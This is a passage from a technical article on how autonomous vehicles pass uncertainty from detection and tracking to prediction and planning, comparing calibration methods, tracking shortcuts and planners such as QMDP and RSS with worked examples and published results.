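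*UTrack* (2024) points out that the detector's confidence score covers only the class, so the tracker receives the box's position with no estimate of its error. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which averages the predicted position and the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. If the detector supplies no variance, engineers fill in a constant. If the prediction and the measurement are both assumed to have an error of 0.5 m, the filter moves the track halfway to the new detection. But if the object is far away and half hidden, and the real measurement error is 2 m, the track should move only 6% of the way. *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss* (2020) reports that a Kalman tracker improved by a large margin when it received the detector's own variances. *UncertaintyTrack* (2024) found similar benefits for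 several other trackers in complex scenes.

A Kalman filter also computes the variance of its own result, which is only a few numbers per object, but the prediction software rarely receives it. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, note that the usual interface carries only the most likely position and speed. The standard box format of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, likewise has no fields for error estimates. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) had to add them to evaluate such estimates in *Query2Uncertainty*.

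### How a label changes the prediction

Prediction software often uses a different motion model for each class. In the bicycle example, suppose a pedestrian would be about 4.5 m further along in three seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A cyclist would speed up and be about 9 m further along, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The car will then be crossing the stretch between 7 and 11 m. (These figures are invented.)

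| Class information passed on | Chance that the person is in the car's path |
|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 0.00003% |
| 55% pedestrian, 45% cyclist | 37% |
| "Cyclist" | 82% |

With only the label, the prediction is confident and the planner treats the road as clear. If the next frame shifts the split to 45/55, the label flips and the estimated risk jumps from almost zero to 82%. With the full distribution, the estimated risk would rise from 37% to 45%.

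Label changes of this kind are fairly common in real data. Ivanovic, Lee and their co-authors found that 2.1% of all road users in a large dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft changed class while being observed. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases, so most of the changes were more than momentary. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test vehicle's software discarded the object's tracking history when the object's label changed.

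### Matching detections to tracks

The tracker also has to match new detections to existing tracks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest method, global nearest-neighbor matching, which picks the assignment with the smallest total mismatch, often based on distance. It is fast and works well in fairly unambiguous scenes, but it keeps only one explanation even when several are plausible.

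Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations, each with its own probability. Suppose two people meet on a pavement, one briefly hides the other, and then they separate. There is a 60% chance that they walked past each other and a 40% chance that both turned back. Nearest-neighbor matching keeps only the first explanation. If the next frame shows a coat color that is four times as likely under the second, a multiple-hypothesis tracker raises the second's probability to 73%. A nearest-neighbor tracker cannot switch to the second explanation, so it continues with each person's history attached to the wrong body.

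*Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019) describes multiple-hypothesis tracking as a Bayesian solution that nobody can run in full. Three tracks and three detections can be matched in 34 ways, because any track may have gone undetected and any detection may belong to none of the tracks. Each of these assignments branches again at the next scan. After ten scans, or one second of lidar data, there are 34¹⁰ possible histories, about 2 quadrillion, even if the number of tracks never grows.

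Practical trackers therefore prune, which means setting the weights of some hypotheses to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one (*Gaussian implementation of the multi-Bernoulli mixture filter*, 2019). One common rule, N-scan pruning, keeps only the hypotheses that agree with the current best one about the scan N steps ago. *An Implementation of the Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Trajectory Filter via Dual Decomposition* (2018) uses this rule and notes that it treats the dropped hypotheses as having negligible weight. Later evidence cannot restore a dropped hypothesis, even if it was the correct one.

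Rescaling also hides how much the tracker has discarded. Bounded conditioning, described earlier, reports the weight of the cases it has not examined as a gap between two bounds. A pruned tracker could report its discarded weight similarly, but after rescaling, its output looks the same whether it dropped 0.1% or 30% of the weight.

Pruning can at least keep more hypotheses where the scene is ambiguous. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) keeps 3 + 5N² hypotheses for each cluster, where N is the number of best hypotheses in the cluster, roughly the number of objects. An isolated car gets 8 hypotheses, and a close group of four pedestrians gets 83. *GNN-PMB* (2022) describes a 3D tracker that carries only the most likely overall hypothesis from one scan to the next.

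A cheaper compromise is to blend the candidates. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give each candidate detection k a weight wₖ according to how well it fits the track, and then combine the positions μₖ and variances σₖ² into one estimate:

μ = Σ wₖμₖ

σ² = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum in σ² is the ordinary measurement error. The second grows with the distance between plausible candidates. For two equally likely candidates 2 m apart, each with an error of 0.3 m, the combined error is 1.04 m. The planner receives this larger error, which indicates that the position is doubtful, but the estimate is centered midway between the candidates, where neither of them is.

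### Estimating a network's uncertainty

Passing on a detector's probabilities helps only if they are roughly right. A detector is calibrated if, among all the boxes it scores at 70%, about 70% are real objects of the stated class. To measure this, researchers sort the detections into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − fraction correct|

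An error of 10% means that the scores are off by ten percentage points on average. Neural networks are often overconfident.

The two best-known remedies, both about a decade old, compare several answers to the same image. A deep ensemble gets them from several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uses one network but randomly switches off some of its connections on each pass. If the answers agree, the detection is probably sound, and the spread of the boxes gives an error estimate for the position. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that early work found deep ensembles well calibrated and much better than MC dropout on unfamiliar inputs. The Laplace approximation instead estimates how far a network's weights could vary and still fit the training data. According to *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026), it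 needs no retraining but requires approximating a very large matrix.

Repeated passes are slow, and even a single pass can take too long. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measured 673 ms for one 3D model before optimization, against a usual limit of 100 ms. Single-pass methods are meant to avoid the repetition. One of them, *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), uses a type of detector that searches an image with a set of learned "queries", each of which may find one object. Training produces five such sets, four of which are normally discarded. GroupEnsemble runs all five in parallel, keeps them from influencing each other, and measures how much their boxes differ.

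The comparison used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and a version of it with simulated fog. Each multi-answer method used five answers.

| Method | Decoder time (ms) | Calibration error, clear (%) | Calibration error, fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 10.7 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| MC dropout, run in parallel | 18.4 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.4 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 53.4 | 9.8 | 12.1 |

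The times cover only the decoder, the last stage of the detector, on a workstation graphics processor. All the methods shared the earlier stages, so an ensemble of complete networks would have taken longer. The deep ensemble was best calibrated, especially in fog, but took five times as long as the ordinary detector. The improvement in clear weather was modest for every method. The larger gain was in the boxes, which the ordinary detector reports without any error estimate. On a score that combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, GroupEnsemble reached 18.8, twice the ordinary detector's 9.4 and close to the deep ensemble's 19.3.

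Beemelmanns and colleagues got a much worse result from repeated passes. They tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, with six passes for each multi-pass method. They also tried isotonic regression, which corrects the scores afterward using a curve fitted on held-out data to map stated confidence to observed frequency. If boxes scored at 80% are real only 60% of the time, it replaces 80% with 60%.

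| Method | Calibration error, camera / lidar (%) | Detection accuracy, camera / lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 8.6 / 15.5 | 38.3 / 54.5 |
| MC dropout | 9.5 / 16.5 | 36.9 / 51.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.1 / 16.0 | 33.2 / 50.8 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 / 1.9 | 38.3 / 54.5 |

Six passes made both calibration and accuracy slightly worse than one, and twelve passes of MC dropout did not help. This happened because the software that groups boxes from different passes merged neighboring objects, and nuScenes has many small objects close together, such as traffic cones. Yang and colleagues worked with eight classes in 2D images, where grouping is easier. Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation therefore depends heavily on the scene and on how engineers merge its outputs.

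For position errors, a single pass did better still. The detector can have an extra output for the standard deviation σ of each coordinate, which Beemelmanns and colleagues trained with the loss

(x̂ − x)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where x̂ is the estimated coordinate and x the true one. Reporting a small σ is costly if the error turns out to be large, and reporting a large σ is always somewhat costly, so the best strategy is to report the typical size of the error. They then checked how often the true position fell inside the stated ranges. For the camera detector, the average gap between the promised and actual frequency was 29 percentage points with the deep ensemble, 4.4 with the extra output and 1.7 after a further correction.

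These corrections assume that conditions stay similar. When Beemelmanns and colleagues degraded the sensor data with effects such as snow, the lidar detector's error after isotonic regression rose from 1.9% to 7.1%, still far below the 22.5% for uncorrected scores. Their own method also measures how unfamiliar each detection is, which takes 0.6 to 9 ms, and had a slightly lower error of 6.9%. A car can therefore have useful probabilities within its deadline, but they will be least reliable in unusual conditions.

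### What prediction gains

Ivanovic, Lee and co-authors built a prediction network called HAICU that takes the full class distribution as input. They tested it on the Lyft data and on PUP, a new dataset of 1,637 scenes from Tokyo with unfiltered class probabilities. The table gives the average error in predicted position after three seconds.

| Prediction network | PUP (m) | Lyft (m) |
|---|---|---|
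| Trajectron++, an earlier network with class-specific parts | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| HAICU with only the top label | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| HAICU with all class probabilities | 1.35 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement over Trajectron++ came from the new design, which uses the same network for every class. The class probabilities reduced the error by about 4% on PUP and 1% on Lyft. They helped little on Lyft because that dataset's classifier put nearly all its probability on one class, even when the class was wrong. The PUP classifier may be underconfident. It was right 96.8% of the time on a separate test set, yet its probabilities were far more spread out than those of a calibrated classifier with that accuracy. A better-calibrated classifier might give a different gain. Computing time was not an obstacle, since HAICU needed less computation for 75 road users than a common image network needs for one image.

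The probabilities also help more in rare cases than average errors suggest. For one vehicle with a very uncertain class, using the full distribution cut the final error by 3.9 m.

Passing on position uncertainty had a larger effect. Ivanovic, Lin and their co-authors ran a real detector and tracker on nuScenes lidar data and compared their network with Trajectron++. The average error after three seconds fell from 3.66 m with Trajectron++ to 3.09 m with the new network. The new network was also much better calibrated, though still badly overconfident. A region that should have contained the true position 86% of the time contained it 55% of the time, compared with 15% for Trajectron++.

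Adding the variance as an input was not enough to make the predictions less confident. The usual training method rewards a network for putting as much probability as possible on the one future that occurred, which encourages narrow predictions. The researchers therefore had to add a penalty for predictions whose spread did not match the tracker's uncertainty. On two pedestrian datasets, the penalty improved calibration but increased the position error from 1.13 to 1.16 m.

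Da Silva Martins and colleagues found the same overconfidence in networks trained on clean data. On real tracker output from a town-center camera, one network's 95% regions contained the true position only 26% of the time. Training with simulated tracking errors, guided by a second network that had access to clean data, raised this to 86%. The regions also became almost ten times larger, which leaves a planner less room to move. All the versions in this comparison received the tracker's uncertainty as an input, so the gain came from the training. In a separate test, the input itself also reduced errors.

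Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared HAICU with Trajectron++ again in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. On PUP, HAICU reduced the three-second error of the best of five predictions from 1.54 to 1.36 m. At eight seconds the errors were 11.75 and 12.25 m, a difference well within the statistical noise, and assuming constant speed gave 12.24 m. They also connected both networks to a planner in the nuPlan simulator and found that HAICU performed better in complex scenarios. But nuPlan supplies no class uncertainty, so that advantage must have come from something else, such as the network's design.

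### Scoring the answer when it arrives

Most of these tests compare a detector's output with the frame it processed, as though the answer had been available immediately. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a stricter test, which compares the latest answer the software has finished at each moment tᵢ with the true scene at tᵢ. A box that fit a car perfectly 100 ms ago counts as an error if the car has since moved out of it.

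On urban video at 30 frames a second, average precision (a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100) fell from 38.0 under ordinary testing to 6.2 under streaming evaluation. Better scheduling, tracking and short-term forecasting raised it to 17.8. A simulation with unlimited processors working in parallel reached only 20.3, because each frame still took as long to process.

They found that a detector should sometimes wait for the next frame instead of starting immediately. Suppose frames arrive every 33 ms and detection takes 60 ms. When the detector finishes a frame, the newest one available is already 27 ms old, and the next is due in 7 ms. The latest finished result is on average 103 ms out of date if the detector always starts immediately, and 93 ms if it always waits for a new frame.

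Later detectors compensate for the delay by predicting ahead. The detector in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) predicts boxes for the next frame, and *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes successors that predict several moments ahead to allow for varying delays. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends streaming evaluation to 3D detection, and *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) extends it to tracking.

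However, streaming evaluation can discourage uncertainty estimates. The deep ensemble that Yang and colleagues tested added 43 ms, more than one frame at 30 frames a second, and a streaming test would penalize that delay. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so better calibration alone does not raise it. In the nuScenes test, isotonic regression reduced the lidar detector's calibration error from 15.5% to 1.9% and left its accuracy score unchanged.

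A more direct test is whether the extra computation improves the car's decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) notes that most work on perception uncertainty does not examine whether resolving it would change the plan. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured something close to this by running the same detector at low and high image resolution and feeding both results to the same driving software. In one test with a braking controller, the higher resolution changed the outcome in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across all their tests, between 34% and 62% of the changes made the outcome worse. In one scene, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software misjudged the bus's position and braked hard even though the bus was not in the way.

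Using high resolution for every frame did not reliably reduce the braking errors. An ideal selector, given the results in advance, removed 31% of them while using high resolution on at most one frame in five. Realistic selectors achieved part of this reduction, but most lost their advantage once Cong and Luong counted the selectors' computing time.

This is consistent with the principle that free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, because that principle assumes the decision-maker weighs all the evidence together. Here the high-resolution result replaced the low-resolution one, and a fixed rule treated every box above the threshold as certain.

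## What prediction and planning leave out, and what it costs

Even with an accurate belief, a planner can make a poor decision because it takes shortcuts of its own. Most of these shortcuts prune the belief tree described earlier by dropping possible states, possible futures or future observations. How much this worsens the decision depends on the situation, and a small example is enough to distinguish the common shortcuts.

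### The parked van

A van parked in a narrow street hides the lane beyond it. The lane is clear with probability 0.9. A car behind the van has four options, with invented costs:

- go past the van, which costs 0 if the lane is clear and 1,000 if it is not;
- take a detour, which costs 20;
- wait, which costs 1 and reveals nothing;
- edge out to look, which costs 4 and reveals the truth.

After waiting or looking, the car chooses again. The best policy is to look, then go if the lane is clear and take the detour if it isn't. Its expected cost is 4 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 6. The table shows the cost four planners would assign to each option and the actual average cost of their choices.

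| Planner | Go | Detour | Wait | Look | Choice | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | 0 | 20 | 1 | 4 | Go | 100 |
| Probabilities, but no future observations | 100 | 20 | 21 | 24 | Detour | 20 |
| QMDP | 100 | 20 | 3 | 6 | Wait | 1 per turn, without end |
| Full belief planning | 100 | 20 | 7 | 6 | Look | 6 |

The first planner treats the lane as clear and drives ahead with a 10% chance of a crash. The second weighs that chance correctly but assumes that no new information will arrive, so looking only delays the same detour. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next action, whatever that action is. It therefore treats waiting as being as informative as looking, and chooses to wait because waiting has a lower penalty. Waiting leaves the belief unchanged, so the car waits again on the next turn.

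### Acting on the most likely state

The most-likely-state assumption discards the most. If π is the best policy for a world in which the state is visible, the planner takes the action

a = π(s*), where s* = argmaxₛ b(s)

This removes the branching over observations. With nine actions and four steps, the planner has 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences to check, compared with 66 million leaves in the full tree with ten observations per step. If the number of states is small, engineers can compute π in advance. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the work per round of that computation as about |A| × |S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.

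In traffic, |S| is large. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe each nearby vehicle with six numbers: its position, speed and acceleration, along the road and across it. With only ten possible values for each number, one vehicle has a million states and three vehicles together have 10¹⁸. Car planners therefore usually search forward from the current situation, and the most-likely-state assumption makes that search far smaller.

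A planner that makes this assumption never acts to gain information. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) points out that such a planner can get stuck, because a belief may never change if no action tests it.

Engineers can commit a planner to a single most likely future without writing that assumption down. *CoPlanner* (2025) points out that the classical formulation of the driving problem, finding the one lowest-cost path, already does this.

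A related shortcut replaces each uncertain quantity with its mean, and sometimes this is exactly right. Herbert Simon showed in 1956 that a planner with a quadratic cost can substitute expected values for uncertain future quantities and lose nothing. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. For a system with noisy sensors, the standard conditions are that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, that the cost is quadratic, and that the noise is Gaussian and simply adds on. One step is enough to see why. If x has mean μ and variance σ², and the cost of choosing u is (x − u)², then

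E[(x − u)²] = (μ − u)² + σ²

The choice of u affects only the first term, so the best u is μ whatever the variance. Under the standard conditions, no control can make later estimates more accurate, so there is no value in choosing a control to gain information. In *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, Birge found conditions under which a simple deterministic method is also optimal for a class of problems with linear costs.

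Keeping a car centered in its lane nearly meets the standard conditions, but avoiding a collision does not, because the penalty jumps at contact. Suppose a car has to stop behind an obstacle. Each meter of unused space carries a penalty of 1, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and the estimated position of the obstacle has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A planner that uses only the mean would stop exactly at the estimated position and hit the obstacle half the time. The plan with the lowest expected penalty stops 1.8 m short. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the best margin is 6.5 m, and a car that still stopped 1.8 m short would hit the obstacle 18% of the time. A fixed safety margin can therefore replace an uncertainty estimate only while the uncertainty stays roughly constant. A planner can adjust the margin if the tracker passes on its variance.

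### A few sampled futures

The next step up is to draw K possible futures φ₁, …, φ_K from the belief and choose the action with the lowest average cost:

Q(a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ C(a, φₖ)

Computation grows in proportion to K, the number of combinations of hidden intentions the planner samples, regardless of how many combinations exist. In the earlier case of ten neighboring vehicles, a planner might sample 64 of the roughly one million combinations.

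A planner that samples possible futures can easily miss an unlikely hazard. In the van example, suppose the planner draws five samples and, like the second planner in the table, ignores later observations. There is a 59% chance that all five show a clear lane, in which case the car goes. The expected cost of planning this way is 67. With 20 samples, the chance falls to 12% and the expected cost to 30. With 64 samples, the expected cost is about 21, close to the 20 of a planner that uses the exact probabilities. But if the car is standing behind the van and draws 20 new samples every 100 ms, there is a 73% chance that at least one set in the first second will be all clear.

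Rarer hazards need far more samples. A hazard with a 1% probability is absent from a set of 64 samples 53% of the time. When Jin and colleagues refine the final path, they address this by sampling dangerous futures more often than they occur and giving them less weight in the average. *CoPlanner* takes a plain average over the futures its network generates, which is correct only if the network generates each future about as often as it would happen. If a generator is trained to produce varied futures instead, a plain average gives a 1% future the same influence as a 50% one.

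### One plan, revised every cycle

An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions. The planner may weigh every state by its probability, but it chooses the whole sequence now:

min over a₀, …, a_T of Σₛ b(s) · C(s, a₀, …, a_T)

*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned sequence of actions as depending only on time, whereas a full policy also depends on what the vehicle observes along the way. The usual remedy, called model predictive control, is to carry out the first fraction of a second of the plan and then calculate a new one from fresh data. Like assuming the most likely state, this avoids branching on possible future observations, but the planner has to evaluate each sequence against many states.

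Replanning lets the car react to new information, but an open-loop planner chooses each plan as if the car could not, which often makes it too cautious. Suppose another car is approaching the same junction from a side road and will give way with probability 0.8. The planner assigns a penalty of 5 to braking gently now, 8 to braking harder in one second, and 1,000 to a collision. Within that second, the other car's speed will show whether it is going to give way. An open-loop planner compares braking now (5), braking later in every case (8) and not braking (an expected 200), so it brakes now. A planner that expects the observation would hold its speed and brake only if necessary, for an expected penalty of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The open-loop car would brake for every such car on a side road, and replanning ten times a second would not help, because the planner would make the same comparison each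 time.

*LookOut* (2021) reports that published planners usually choose one path that is good on average over the predicted futures, even though only one of those futures will happen.

Many planners also leave out how other road users will react to the car. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes planners that take predictions of other road users as given from those that model how road users respond to the car's actions. Jin and colleagues' planner is the first kind, because its simulated neighbors follow their sampled paths whatever the car does. In dense traffic, a car that plans this way can merge only into a gap that already exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule with the same effect, under which a car changes lanes only if everyone else can continue undisturbed. They argue that in most societies such a car would block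 traffic.

### Assuming the uncertainty will disappear

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP. It first works out Q_MDP(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with the state visible, and averages this over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

QMDP uses the probabilities to choose the immediate action and lets later actions differ from one future to another. It would handle the side-road example well, because it assumes the other driver's intention will be known one step later, and in this case it will be. It also takes little computation, because after the first action each sampled state has its own search tree with no observation branches. With 64 samples, nine actions and four steps, there are about 420,000 leaves instead of 66 million, and separate processor cores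 can search the trees at the same time.

QMDP's cost estimates are never higher than the true minimum, because the planner assumes it will get information that it may not get. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a still simpler method, which assumes that the state is visible from the start. In the van example, this method gives an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 3 for QMDP and a true minimum of 6.

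*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption crude, because it ignores how future observations could improve later decisions. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) finds the same weakness in a related method, hindsight optimization, which assumes that nothing the vehicle does can change its uncertainty. Neither planner has a reason to take extra actions to gather information, because one assumes the information will arrive anyway and the other assumes it never will.

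The car behind the van waits forever only because its planner scores some idle action better than looking and because idling reveals nothing. On a real street, the van may drive off or a cyclist may come out from behind it, and the car will then use that observation in its next plan. Jin and colleagues make this point in defense of their own QMDP planner, which still benefits from information the car receives without seeking it.

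The first condition makes QMDP harder to test. If the car had no option to wait, QMDP would choose to look, at an estimated cost of 6, and would appear to be gathering information sensibly. But it would choose looking only because that was the lowest-cost way to reach the next step, and it would choose a lower-cost maneuver even if the view were worse. A test in which the car edges out correctly therefore does not show that the planner accounts for the benefit of a better view.

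### Rules for the worst case

Instead of weighing possible futures, a planner can prepare for the worst one. The simplest version minimizes the highest cost that could occur:

min over a of maxₛ C(s, a)

*RACP* (2024) uses a planner of this sort for comparison, which looks for a single path that is robust against every predicted future regardless of its probability. In the van example, this planner would take the detour, which is reasonable at a 10% risk, but it would also do so at a 0.1% risk, when going straight past has an expected cost of only 1.

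Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of worst-case rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in their 2017 paper. It limits what a planner may do and leaves the choice of route and speed within those limits to the planner. The basic rule sets the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

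or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The front car brakes at no more than b_max, and the rear car then brakes at no less than b_min. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond by braking at least that hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that follows the rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car stays within its limit and does not reverse. They extended the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects, and proved that if everyone on the road complied, there would be no collisions.

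Checking each neighbor separately greatly reduces the computation. The car works out how much it may accelerate with respect to each one and applies the strictest limit. Ten neighbors need ten checks, and the definitions ensure that the limits never contradict each other. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that considering the worst case also removes the need to estimate anyone's intentions.

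The uncertainty remains in the choice of constants. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more (b_min) and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² (b_max), the safe gap is 40 m. Raising b_min to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 22 m. If b_min stays at 4 m/s² but the front car could stop instantly, the gap is 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow with gaps that large, and they argue that regulators should set the values.

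The response time also has to cover slow cycles. The formula gives 41 m for the mean latency of 522 ms that He and Shi measured on their Autoware vehicle, and 71 m for the slowest response of 1,418 ms.

RSS treats everything inside the limits as about to happen and everything outside them as impossible. This matters most for things the car cannot see. If the car had to assume the worst about every hidden area, it could never pull out from behind a building, because another car could always be approaching fast enough to cause a crash. The rules therefore let it assume that hidden road users behave reasonably and that a hidden pedestrian will not step out in front of it. One of the paper's examples is a child behind a parked car. If the hazard behind the van were such a pedestrian, RSS would allow the car to go, as the most-likely-state planner does, at the same expected cost of 100.

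Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to define when a car is responsible for a crash. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light and the car has no room to stop, the car is not responsible under the rules. The expected harm is the same whoever is to blame, so a car that complies with RSS still needs a planner that weighs such cases. The proofs also assume that measured positions and speeds are exact. The paper deals with sensor errors separately, by requiring at least two independent systems that can each detect every object.

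### Measuring the loss

Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, has a standard measure of what a simplified plan costs. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, gave it its name. For a problem in which the aim is to minimize cost,

value of the stochastic solution = EEV − RP

EEV is the expected cost of the plan that would be best if every uncertain quantity took its mean value. RP is the expected cost of the best plan that takes the uncertainty into account. Both plans must be evaluated under the real probabilities. Code from KTH, a Swedish technical university, calculates EEV for a farm by fixing the crop areas that would be best in a normal year and recalculating the cost over all the possible scenarios.

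"Clear" and "blocked" have no mean, so the van example uses the most likely state instead. EEV is then 100 and RP is 6, for a loss of 94. Ignoring the 10% risk accounts for 80 of this, and not planning to look accounts for the other 14. The loss from any other shortcut can be calculated the same way, by subtracting RP from the shortcut's expected cost. The KTH code also calculates the value of perfect information, which is RP minus the expected cost for a planner that always knows the true state. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the cost of looking.

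The most-likely-state planner loses nothing if the probability that the lane is blocked is below about 0.4%, because going straight past is then the best choice. Most moments of ordinary driving are probably like this. If one decision in a thousand resembles the parked van and the planner loses nothing on the rest, the average loss is 0.094 units per decision. That would be hard to notice in an average score, even though each of the rare cases carries a 10% risk of a crash.

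### What companies have disclosed

Public information about planners in commercial vehicles is incomplete and comes mostly from the companies themselves. Tesla has described its planner in some detail. According to the trade outlet 42HOW's *Tesla AI Day in the Eyes of a Layman (3)*, the 2021 version searched for a smooth path about 10 seconds long, and vision and planning together produced a new result every 27 ms. At 45 mph, that path is about 200 m long, and the car covers about half a meter of it between results. The system therefore replanned very often, but these figures don't show how many possible futures the search considered.

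A year later Tesla explained how it met its deadline. 42HOW's *2022 AI Day* (2022) reports that an unprotected left turn can involve more than 20 road users and over 100 combinations of paths, and that the planner has 50 ms to decide. Numerical optimization takes 1 to 5 ms per path, or 100 to 500 ms for 100 paths. Tesla added a small neural network, trained on data from human drivers and a slow offline solver, that proposes a path in 0.1 ms, or 100 paths in 10 ms. The planner also examines the most promising options first and drops poor ones early, such as a turn that cuts in front of a pedestrian. So the deadline did lead to an approximation here, but 42HOW's account does not explain how the planner weighs two possible behaviors of the same pedestrian.

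Elluswamy (2022), of Tesla's Autopilot team, gave a clearer case in his *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*. To brake smoothly, a car has to determine several seconds ahead whether it can still avoid a collision. Searching for the answer could take seconds or minutes, so Tesla trained a network to estimate, in a few microseconds, the probability that a collision is avoidable from a given position, speed and heading. The network uses another network's map of the space around the car, which gives the probability that each small volume is occupied. In this part of the system, a tight deadline led to an approximation that kept the probabilities.

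In the same talk, Elluswamy describes a car that creeps forward when trees hide a crossing road, until it can see past them. This is the "look" option from the van example. He presents it as one of several control policies for hidden areas, and a car can follow such a policy without calculating how useful the view would be. Supplying the maneuver directly is a sensible fix for a planner that would never choose it, as long as the engineers have anticipated the kind of place where the car needs it.

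Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera images and other inputs directly into driving commands. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, gives two separate reasons that bear on uncertainty: separate modules struggle to pass on how uncertain the raw measurements are, and a neural network's running time is easier to predict. He was presenting his own company's product, but his first point agrees with the measurements of perception software described earlier.

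Removing the interfaces also removes the places where engineers could read off a probability. Elluswamy says that engineers can attach probes that show the network's 3D picture of the scene or a written explanation of its reasoning, but that writing out these explanations while driving would take too long. Engineers then have to rely mostly on testing to find out whether the network gives a 10% hazard its proper weight.

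Other companies have made different compromises. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a single network that takes the perception software's output and returns one path. A small layer of fixed rules guarantees certain behavior, such as stopping a minimum distance before a red light. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, considers planning directly from sensor data to be the design that loses the least information, but also hard to interpret and fragile in unfamiliar conditions. Predicting which parts of the scene will be occupied preserves nearly as much information, but existing methods often waste computation on places the vehicle could never reach.

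Jin and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, write that prediction software commonly generates a fixed set of paths before planning begins. The planner then cannot determine how the predictions would change if the car slowed down or edged forward, however much time it has.

### Comparing planners in simulation

Rhinehart and colleagues tested planners in CARLA, a driving simulator, on scenarios with several interacting vehicles. Planners whose actions did not depend on later observations, including several based on recent neural networks, failed at these tasks. Their own method, which learns from recorded behavior how its actions should depend on what other drivers do, performed significantly better. They built the benchmark themselves to test this ability, so the results show that lacking it can severely hurt performance, but not how often such situations arise.

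Jin and colleagues' tests on nuPlan are more representative of ordinary traffic. Their planner samples 64 futures and uses QMDP. HyP-DESPOT samples the same number but plans with future observations instead of making the QMDP assumption. PDM-Hybrid uses a single forecast, in which everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and compliance with traffic rules. In each test, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car.

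| Planner | Regular scenes, replayed / reactive | Hard scenes, replayed / reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid, one future | 92.8 / 92.1 | 66.1 / 76.1 |
| HyP-DESPOT, 64 futures | 93.3 / 93.1 | 81.8 / 82.8 |
| QMDP planner, 64 futures | 94.4 / 93.2 | 82.8 / 84.2 |

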